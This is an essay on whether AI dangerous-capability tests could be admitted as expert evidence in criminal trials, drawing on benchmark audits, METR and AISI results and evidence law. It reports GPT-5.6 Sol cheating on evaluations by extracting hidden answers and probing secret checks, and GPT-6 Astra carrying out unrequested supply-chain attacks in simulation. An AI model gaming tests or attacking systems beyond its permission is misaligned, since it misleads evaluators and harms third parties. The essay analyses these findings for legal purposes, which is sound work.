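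Widely used tests contain faults like this. SWE-bench Pro has a model make changes to real software and then runs automatic checks on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for an older test whose problems and answers had leaked into models' training data. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, counted 200 as broken, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. Software engineers, five to a task, counted 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken overall.

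Some faulty checks require details that the instructions never mentioned, so they reject correct answers and make a model look weaker than it is. Others test too little and pass incomplete work, which can make an incapable model look capable. A defendant would care about this second fault. The agents found it to be the main problem in 4.1 per cent of tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 per cent.

The best models score higher than the audit suggests they should. Even without counting the tasks with weak checks, about 23 to 25 per cent of the set is broken, so a model that failed all of those tasks could score at most about 77 per cent. OpenAI puts the top pass rate at 80.3 per cent. At least one model must be passing tasks whose checks require things the instructions omit or even contradict. It may be guessing well from the surrounding code or have seen the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company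 that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A prosecutor who relied on SWE-bench Pro in the spring could have cited a leading developer's endorsement of the test, but by the end of July the developer had retracted it, and the defence could have cited that. The audit at least gives lawyers some figures to use in arguing about the method's error rate, which is one of the Daubert factors. Nobody has published a similar audit for most dangerous-capability tests.

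### Three scores for one model

Even with a sound grader, testers have to decide what to do about a model that cheats. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a "50 per cent time horizon", which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid code in its trial submissions to discover the secret checks.

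| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of competing models at software and research tasks, based partly on other scores that OpenAI shared.

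Suppose a statute banned releasing a model that can do software work that takes a skilled person 40 hours. Releasing GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's standard rule but illegal if METR left out the cheating attempts, so the choice of rule would decide the case. Each side's expert could defend the rule that suited that side, but the prosecution's position would be stronger if the testers had adopted its rule before they saw the results.

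How to score cheating also depends on what the charge is about. Counting it as failure makes sense for a question about software engineering, since a model that steals the answer hasn't written the program. But if the charge is about hacking, stealing the answer is itself some evidence of the ability. An expert who followed METR's standard rule in a hacking case would discard relevant evidence, and she ought to describe those runs to the jury separately.

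### From the mock-up to a working network

The Last Ones is an unusually realistic test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as an attack on a network of many machines, in which the model has to steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and take sensitive data from a protected database. The paper groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones and gives the model credit for each one it reaches. The milestones are a doubtful measure for a criminal charge, because an intruder who is stopped before reaching the database has not completed the attack, though he may have committed other crimes on the way.

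AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody has gained access to the network. It wouldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Defenders could make a very large difference. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a real security team had a 5 per cent chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps. The model would get through all 32 only about 19 per cent of the time, and its 30 per cent success rate would fall to about 6 per cent. The true chance of detection at a particular bank or hospital may be unknown, and a juror would have to guess.

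An expert can include these conditions in her finding. AISI does this for a different set of tests, estimating that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. It adds that this holds in its own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and only for tasks similar to those it used. A jury can believe a statement like that more easily than a bare claim that the model can hack, but the statement also proves less. The prosecutor would still need evidence that the networks in the charge resemble the ones in the test.

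Some testers avoid part of this problem by using real targets. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no weaknesses planted in advance, and the model solved 86. It found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database program that would let an attacker run commands on the server. A defence lawyer can't call that program a mock-up, but she could still question the test settings. For the browser challenges, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, and an attacker would need a further flaw to get round it on an ordinary computer. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular says the model's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets.

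### Novices in a laboratory

For biological weapons, a common proxy task is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. According to a researcher writing for METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialities. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, says that it measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. The defence could quote that statement to the jury.

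*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. All the work was done on a computer. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, novices without it 5.1 per cent, and experts working without AI 22.2 per cent. According to the abstract, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate over all the tasks. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. Accuracy itself was about 5 per cent without AI and a little over 17 per cent with it, which is less than three and a half times as high. An expert witness who testified that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate would be open to challenge in cross-examination.

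*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in an actual laboratory. Luca Righetti, who had called for trials of this kind, is one of its senior authors. The team recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, without the companies' safety filters. Over eight weeks, without being taught how, they tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes. Together, these three tasks imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

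The models made no detectable difference to whether beginners finished the laboratory work. They often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A jury that heard only the virology scores might wrongly think the models had given beginners the skills of a virologist.

The trial doesn't prove that the models were harmless, though. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent in the two groups, and so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers later estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A prosecutor could fairly say that AI probably helped somewhat, but a juror who had to be sure of it would have good reason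 to acquit on this evidence.

The result also comes from models of mid-2025, and a similar finding about hacking went out of date quickly. Sperisen and colleagues note that their organisation, RAND, had earlier tested whether the chatbots of 2025 helped people with hacking exercises and found no statistically significant benefit. In 2026 RAND gave the same exercises to an AI agent that runs commands itself, and it solved each of them in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Much of the difficulty had apparently been that a person had to carry out the chatbot's advice. An agent can hack without that person, but somebody still has to do laboratory work by hand, so the biology result may last longer. A developer charged over a model released in late 2026 would still be unwise to rely on the biology result.

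Even a novice who had completed all three tasks would have been far from causing a death. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one process. A real attacker would also have to obtain a dangerous virus or its DNA, produce enough of it and release it without being caught. No test of the model covers those steps. If the statute required proof of them, the prosecutor would have to call other witnesses, such as a virologist to explain how hard the remaining work is and a DNA supplier to describe what it checks before shipping an order.

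## Getting the expert's testimony admitted

However carefully the prosecution's expert reasons from her forty runs, the jury won't hear her unless the judge lets her testify. In federal court that decision depends on Rule 702. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), she needs relevant knowledge, training or experience, and the prosecution must show that four things are more likely than not true:

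- (a) her specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- (b) she has sufficient facts or data for her testimony;
- (c) her principles and methods are reliable;
- (d) her opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case.

The first two requirements should cause little trouble. Jurors can't follow forty logs of typed commands without help, and the logs are the data on which the expert's testimony is based. The parties will argue about (c) and (d).

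Condition (d) has had this wording since December 2023. Before then, the judge had to decide whether the expert had applied her methods reliably. Now the judge must look at the opinion itself, because an expert can carry out every step properly and still claim more than the steps support. The same amendment wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule. The standard wasn't new, but Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the conditions as matters for the jury to weigh. Furman is the judge who chairs that committee, which drafts the federal evidence rules.

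Concerns about forensic science led to the amendment. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account, describes a request from Eric Lander, who was reviewing forensic testimony for a council of White House science advisers. He asked whether the rules committee could change a comma in the rule just to publish a long note on reliability. It could not, because a note may only explain a real change. When the committee did amend the rule, it used the note to tell forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty for subjective methods, and to advise judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

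### Three Supreme Court cases

Judges rely on three civil cases to apply Rule 702. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced an older test, which admitted a scientific technique only if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. The Court gave judges five factors to consider, none of them decisive: whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether any standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

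*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) held that the judge must also check the reliability of testimony from experts who aren't scientists, such as the tyre-failure analyst in that case. A judge therefore doesn't have to decide whether testing AI models is a science. The Court also said that an expert should be as rigorous in the witness box as in her ordinary work. AISI's written conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview was limited to small, weakly defended company systems that someone had already got into. If an AISI tester left out those conditions in court, the defence could cite the written conclusion to argue that her testimony was less rigorous than her ordinary work.

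Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs for his lung cancer, and some of his experts relied on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The payroll case has a roughly similar gap between the third and fourth steps of the expert's reasoning, where she moves from the testers' mock-up to a working office network.

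*Joiner* also held that appeal courts may overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same evaluation, and both rulings could stand.

### What the DNA software had behind it

The prosecution's most useful precedent is *United States v. Gissantaner*, a 2021 Sixth Circuit opinion by Judge Sutton about DNA evidence. According to the opinion, a neighbour told the police that Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon, had a gun, and officers found a pistol in a chest belonging to his roommate. The pistol carried a mixture of several people's DNA, of which Gissantaner's might account for only 7 per cent. A person can't separate such a mixture by eye, so Michigan's police laboratory used a program called STRmix.

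STRmix calculates a likelihood ratio. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, explains this as the probability of the DNA profile if the suspect had contributed to the mixture, divided by its probability if he hadn't. For the pistol, the ratio was 49 million. The ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the probability that he is guilty.

The trial judge held a Daubert hearing, a pre-trial hearing on whether to admit expert evidence, and excluded the result. According to Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020), which reports a group of scholars' submission to the appeal court, the judge was mainly concerned that the laboratory hadn't properly checked the software on samples as complex as this one.

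The Sixth Circuit reversed. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, scientists can test STRmix, more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it by the time of the hearing, its error rate is low, and laboratories across the country use it. In one study the court relied on, the program correctly excluded people known not to have contributed to a DNA mixture 99.1 per cent of the time. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, later ruled the same way on a rival program, TrueAllele, and agreed with nearly all of the Sixth Circuit's reasoning.

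A prosecutor would say that differences between the mock-up and a real office, like the laboratory's missing checks, are a matter for cross-examination once the method itself is sound. But the Sixth Circuit ruled two years before the amendment, which directs judges to decide for themselves whether the opinion reflects a reliable application of the method. The defence would also point out that STRmix could be tested because scientists mix DNA from people they have chosen, so they know the right answer and can count how often the program gets it wrong. AI testers rarely have a right answer to compare with.

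### Testing the test, and letting others check it

Under Daubert, a court considers whether anyone has tested the evaluation itself. A prosecutor may offer the thousands of times AI testers run their models as proof of this, but those runs test the models rather than the evaluation. The equivalent of a known DNA mixture would be a set of models whose ability to attack real networks had been independently established. Testers could then check whether the mock-up distinguishes the models that can attack real networks from those that can't.

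Nobody has such a set for hacking. The nearest thing is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a real company using the kind of ability the benchmark was meant to measure. One incident isn't enough to calculate an error rate, but it shows that success at these tasks can carry over to real targets. Irregular's challenges also help because they use off-the-shelf software, which makes the test somewhat closer to real conditions.

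Biology is worse for the prosecution, because the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was roughly the right experiment, and AI gave beginners no detectable help in finishing the work. The trial was small, but the best available evidence doesn't support the claim that a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test predicts that a novice could make a virus. If an expert offered the score as proof of that ability, *Joiner* would let the judge exclude her testimony on that point. She could still offer it as proof that the model knows a great deal about virology.

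Both kinds of test have had little peer review. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, write that developers often present their evaluations like scientific papers but leave out basic details of method, and that these reports often fall short of scientific standards of evidence. They also write that evaluators work under intense time pressure because companies release models on commercial schedules. These criticisms come from inside the field, since several of the paper's contributors work for METR and for SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped create the virology test.

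Developers have good reason to leave some details out of their reports, since a full account of a biology test could help somebody build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. *Daubert* doesn't require publication in every case, so a judge could give this review some credit, though it is much less scrutiny than fifty articles by people free to disagree would provide.

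### Error rates and the answers that don't count

An error rate depends on what researchers count as an error, and Maryland's highest court faced that problem in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). A firearms examiner had told a murder jury that bullets from the scene came from Kobina Abruquah's revolver. Examiners compare the marks a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases, and may report a match, no match, or an inconclusive result.

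One of the studies before the court, by David Baldwin and colleagues at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa (2014), included 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases that came from different guns. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 22, correctly ruled one out in 1,421, and called the other 735 inconclusive. The error rate is 1 per cent if inconclusive answers count as acceptable, 1.5 per cent if they are left out, and 35 per cent if they count as errors.

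The choice matters because an examiner who knows they are being tested may answer "inconclusive" in a hard case, but declare a match in a real investigation where the police already have a suspect. The court held, four to three, that the examiner should not have given an unqualified opinion that the bullets came from this gun. The studies supported only the weaker statement that the marks were consistent with this gun.

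AI testing also produces inconclusive results. Suppose a defence expert rereads the logs of 100 passes recorded by the payroll testers' grading program. She finds two that are plainly false and fifteen where the log is too damaged to tell. The false-pass rate is 2 per cent if she counts the fifteen as correct, 2.4 per cent if she excludes them and 17 per cent if she counts them as false. METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a similar choice about how to treat cheating. An expert who fixes her rule in advance and gives the judge every version of the figure is in a much better position than one who offers only the lowest.

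The error rate a judge would most want, more than the rate of grading errors, is how often a model that passes the mock-up can't attack a real network. Testers can't yet estimate this for any evaluation. The note to the 2023 amendment asks for an estimate only "where possible", so the lack of one doesn't automatically make the testimony inadmissible.

### Standards, and acceptance for what purpose

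DNA laboratories work under published guidelines, outside inspections and, if they use the national DNA database, requirements set by the FBI. AI testers have nothing comparable. In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues found no widely used standard even for documenting dangerous-capability tests, so they wrote STREAM, a voluntary checklist. Its first version covers question-and-answer tests for chemical and biological risks, though its designers think extending it to hacking would be fairly easy.

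STREAM could help a judge assess the testimony, because it recommends that a report give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. If another model did the grading, the report should state whether anyone compared its grades with a human's. The report should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous capability, what evidence would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. These last items suit a criminal trial particularly well, because an expert with a dated record of the conditions from before the test can answer the suspicion that she chose the threshold after seeing the score.

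STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could describe a badly designed test in perfect detail and get full marks, so compliance helps the judge examine a method but doesn't show that the method is reliable.

The prosecution can easily show that capability evaluations are widely used, since the leading developers, AISI, CAISI and METR all run them. General acceptance is harder to show, because these organizations accept the tests mainly as a reason for caution, and a method can be generally accepted for one purpose and not for another. Righetti, a co-author of STREAM, doubts that a passed test proves danger. Evaluators would probably agree that the payroll model reached the server, but many would hesitate to say that it could do the same at a bank.

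### When a model does the marking

In the payroll case a short program checks whether the model has reported the secret string, and any programmer can explain how that program works. Many biology tests have written answers that need judging, and testers often use another language model to grade them. The expert then relies on AI to form her opinion, and courts have begun to rule on witnesses who do that.

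A memorandum in the May 2026 papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) discusses two of these rulings. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had valued patents with two commercial tools. He couldn't explain how one of them produced its scores, and he had given equal weight to the other's inputs without a reason. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York judge rejected calculations that an expert had checked with Microsoft Copilot. The expert couldn't remember his prompt, and Copilot gave a different figure each time the court asked it the same question.

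Neither ruling concerns expert testimony about the model itself. The payroll expert needn't explain why the model typed a particular command, just as a witness who has watched a dog open a gate can testify that the dog is able to do it without explaining its brain. But the rulings would matter a great deal to an expert who testified that a grading model had marked 80 per cent of the answers about growing viruses as correct.

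She could still satisfy the judge without explaining the grader's inner workings. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, whose article the memorandum excerpts, argue that good test results can stand in for an explanation. They borrow a question from a well-known AI textbook about whether to trust a new aircraft with a detailed theory of its safety or one that has flown a hundred times. A grader's comparable record might be its results on 500 answers that two virologists marked without seeing its verdicts. Feigenson and Carney add that nobody appears to have tested generative AI to Daubert's standard yet.

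An expert who uses AI this way should also save her prompts. *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (Scarinci Hollenbeck, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* ordered a party to hand over its expert's AI prompts as part of her methodology, though the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. It also describes a Texas case in which 3M's expert, without a court order, produced some 350 pages of ChatGPT history during pre-trial questioning, including a request to show that 3M was "0% at fault". A prompt telling a grader to look for signs of danger would give a cross-examiner similar material. Both cases were civil, and criminal trials have their own disclosure rules.

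### The rule on AI evidence that stalled

The drafting committee has also tried to write a rule specifically for AI. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reprints proposed Rule 707 as released for comment in August 2025. The rule would require machine-generated evidence to meet Rule 702's four conditions when a party offers it without an expert and it would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. Furman gives the example of a person who runs a facial-recognition program and reports a match without knowing how the system works.

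The Justice Department, which has a seat on the committee, cast the only vote against publishing the proposal. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department later sent a 13-page letter predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". Others complained that "machine-generated" covered too much. On 7 May 2026 the committee looked at a new draft, limited to artificial intelligence, that would require the party to give notice and would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. The draft would need another round of public comment, which the committee decided not to request until it had heard from technical experts.

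*Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study in June, and that the department considered Rule 702 already sufficient. When the experts appeared in Boston on 15 October, they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026). By 3 November officials were moving towards shelving the project (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*).

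Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would rarely affect a capability evaluation, because it applies only where no expert testifies, and a prosecutor with forty test runs will want an expert to explain them. The model's commands also aren't opinions, just as the bullet holes from a test-fired rifle aren't. The rule might apply if a prosecutor had an AI system read ten thousand logs and count the real break-ins, and then offered the total through a paralegal.

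The draft's explanatory note could still help a judge applying Rule 702 to a model-graded test. It suggests asking whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to those of the case, what records the system keeps, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it.

### State courts and England

Several large states, including New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and California, still use versions of the test that *Daubert* replaced in federal court. The test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a court in Washington, D.C., refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because scientists hadn't generally accepted it. California's version, from *People v. Kelly* (1976), also requires a qualified witness and proof that the testers followed the correct procedures in that case. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*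 (2012), California judges must separately exclude speculative opinions.

Under *Frye*, the judge decides only whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method, so the dispute would be about who belongs to that community. *People v. Williams* (2020) would help the defence. New York City's medical examiner had built its own DNA-mixture program and was the only laboratory using it. The state's highest court held that a trial judge should not have admitted the program's results without a hearing, and wanted support from people with no professional interest in the program. A prosecutor in New York who relied on a test that one company had designed, run and defended would face the same objection. She would do better with a test that AISI, METR and university researchers had all used.

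English judges consider much the same questions as those in Daubert, although no statute lists them. The common law requires expert opinion to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Part 19 of the Criminal Procedure Rules requires the expert's report to include what the court needs to judge that reliability, and to summarise the range of opinion where experts differ. An accompanying practice direction lists factors including the quality of the data, the margin of uncertainty, review by other experts, and, for an opinion that relies on an inference, whether the expert has explained how safe the inference is. This last factor applies to the inference from the mock-up to the office.

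Part 19 may change the expert's behaviour more than the judge's ruling does. Her duty to the court overrides her duty to the prosecutor who called her, and she must disclose anything that might undermine her opinion. The court can order the two sides' experts to meet before trial and write down what they agree on. In the payroll case they would probably agree quickly about the twelve successes, so the trial could concentrate on the office.

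English courts have also been more willing to admit expert opinions that don't include a number. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the Court of Appeal allowed experts to evaluate tiny DNA mixtures without giving a statistical probability, provided the jury understood the evidence's limits.

### How much the expert may claim

A prosecutor can argue that the payroll expert's evidence is close to plain observation. The expert gave the model a task, the model did it, and she can show the jury every command. Companies use similar tests to decide whether to release their own products, and judges count it in an expert's favour that her test wasn't invented for the trial. Daubert called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions to the jury "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". The defence can use all of them, and it can build its own mock-up.

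The defence would reply that the expert's observations cover only the mock-up. She has no error rate or binding standards for inferring anything beyond it, and some of her own colleagues doubt her inference. Jurors can't check it, and may take "dangerous capability" to be a scientific category with an agreed meaning. The defence would argue that the 2023 amendment is meant to stop judges from leaving this kind of gap to the jury.

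Both arguments are good, and they are mostly about different sentences. A judge doesn't have to choose between admitting everything and excluding everything. She can go through what the expert proposes to say:

- "The model reached the payroll server in 12 of 40 runs on our test network." This should come in almost anywhere, provided she has read the logs.
- "It can take over a small, weakly defended office network once somebody has access to one machine." This probably comes in if she can show how the mock-up resembles such offices, and say what it leaves out.
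- "It can carry out network attacks." A careful judge should exclude this one, because it drops all the conditions that make the second statement defensible.

Courts have divided firearms evidence in a similar way. In *United States v. Glynn* (2008), a New York federal judge let an examiner say only that it was more likely than not that the bullets and cartridge cases came from a particular gun. That falls well short of the criminal standard, so the prosecution needed other evidence. It would also need other evidence to supplement a narrowed opinion about a model, at least under a statute worded "is capable of". A network administrator might supply some of it by telling the jury how many real offices have the weaknesses the testers planted.

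The judge will have to hold the lawyers to the narrower wording as well. Rule 704(b) bars the expert from saying whether the company knew what its model could do, because in a federal criminal trial the jury alone decides the defendant's state of mind. No rule is as specific about closing arguments, and a prosecutor whose expert has testified only that the model can break into "a small, weakly defended office network" will be tempted to tell the jury that it can hack anyone.

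## Disputes over how hard the testers pushed the model

Even if the judge lets the payroll expert say only that the model can take over a small, weakly defended office network, the defence can still ask what she did to make it succeed. Most of the choices that testers make during elicitation change the score. Suppose they tried four set-ups, with forty runs each:

| Set-up | What the testers used | Runs that reached the payroll server |
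|---|---|---|
| As sold | The company's product, with its refusals and filters | 0 of 40 |
| Simple harness | Safeguards off, 2 million tokens a run | 2 of 40 |
| Better harness | Safeguards off, improved software, 50 million tokens a run | 12 of 40 |
| Further training | The better harness, after two weeks' training on similar networks | 27 of 40 |

The prosecution's twelve successes came from the better harness, so the company's lawyer will tell the jury that the testers built something no customer had. If the company's own tests used the simple harness, the prosecutor will answer that the company barely tried to find the capability. Both complaints may be fair, and how much each matters depends on the wording of the offence.

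It also matters what the testers changed. They do not change the model's weights when they improve the harness, increase the budget, or switch off a classifier, a separate program that watches the model's work and blocks dangerous activity. Further training changes the weights and so produces a new snapshot.

### What budgets and harnesses add to a score

A larger token budget lets a model keep trying for longer. In AISI's set of narrow hacking tasks, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The Decoder reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens also improved results on software tasks, by about 25 per cent.

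On longer attacks, nobody has found the point where extra computing budget stops helping. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that each tenfold increase in budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when its runs reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. An expert can therefore testify to what a model did on a given budget, but not to the most it could do.

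Large token budgets are also fairly cheap. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than The Last Ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it using a median of 73.1 million tokens, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is about $2.30 per million tokens, so an attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens would cost less than $6. A prosecutor could ask the company's expert whether a thief who wanted a payroll database would give up after spending $6.

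The harness can matter even more than the budget. The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a harmless set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The run with the adapter cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter.

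ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The adapter score seems more relevant to an offence defined by what a system can do. Experts can easily confuse the two, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had also printed, set Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter against 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol with the Standard harness. A prosecution chart with the same mistake would exaggerate how fast the danger was growing.

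Two months earlier OpenAI had complained that ARC Prize's harness underestimated its models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent after OpenAI turned on two settings used in its own products. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends relying on tests that use those settings because they best match real use. A developer that takes this position on puzzle games can hardly defend using a bare harness to test for network attacks. But the same recommendation supports the defence's argument that the jury should judge the product as customers use it, with its safeguards on.

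### A version that no customer had

AISI switches safeguards off to find out what a model can do under conditions available to a capable human attacker, and OpenAI has said the purpose is to measure underlying capability. Neither reason means that the public could get the same result.

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a test's set-up affects what its result can prove. Testers gave the model a hacking exercise and checked whether it would attack software outside the exercise. It completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

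AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this activity, so the 29.2 per cent is not the rate at which the public product would complete such attacks. The figure is mainly evidence of propensity, because nobody asked for the attacks. It is weak evidence that the attacks would work, because Astra never had to get past a real computer's defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the testers used language models to simulate the whole scenario.

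The prompts would also come up in cross-examination. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A defence lawyer would say that the testers had effectively given permission. The prosecutor would point out that Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise to listed, local systems.

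Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made much the same point as the defence about an earlier AISI exercise in which agents attacked real targets. He found the result unsurprising because AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled their classifiers. A juror might agree with him and still conclude that the models were able to carry out the attacks.

How well this objection works in the payroll case depends on the charge. It is strong if the charge is releasing a system that "exhibits" the ability, because the product failed in all forty attempts. It is much weaker if the charge is *developing* such a system, since the company had the version without safeguards even if its customers didn't. If the offence covers a system that "can easily be modified", the M14 factors apply to the work needed to turn the product into the version that succeeded.

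Hawley and Murphy's proposal would require results from more than one set-up. A prosecutor could use the better harness to prove "hacking capabilities", but the company's best evidence that its safeguards were reasonable is the product's forty failures. The jury would also need to know what kind of account the testers used. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, so a test from a flagged account may not show what an ordinary customer would get.

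The objection is also stronger against extra training than against a new harness. Many customers write their own harnesses, so a company that sells access to its model for that purpose can't treat a harness as foreign to the product. But in two weeks of training on practice networks, the testers may have taught the model the skill in the charge. The defence should ask for the result from before that training, which in the payroll case is still twelve successes.

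Testers can also make the target easier by accident. In Zero Energy, a mistake in the network's router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off one of Windows's main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI concedes that the router mistake started the models from a position of "assumed compromise". The defence could fairly insist that the expert limit her opinion to an attacker who is already inside the network.

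But the mistakes don't explain the whole result. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. If the mistakes alone had been enough, the older model should sometimes have got in. The payroll testers could run the same check by putting a much weaker model in their better harness. If it also reached the server in about a third of its runs, the harness would account for most of the original success.

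### The rifle that fired once

The rifle in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Olofson* (2009) didn't fire automatically when a government expert first tested it. David Olofson had lent the rifle, an AR-15 with four parts from the army's M-16, to Robert Kiernicki. He told Kiernicki that with the selector switch in its one unmarked position, the gun would fire three rounds with one pull of the trigger and then jam. Kiernicki tried this several times at a shooting range, and each time the gun fired three or four rounds and jammed. Someone reported automatic gunfire, and the police took the rifle.

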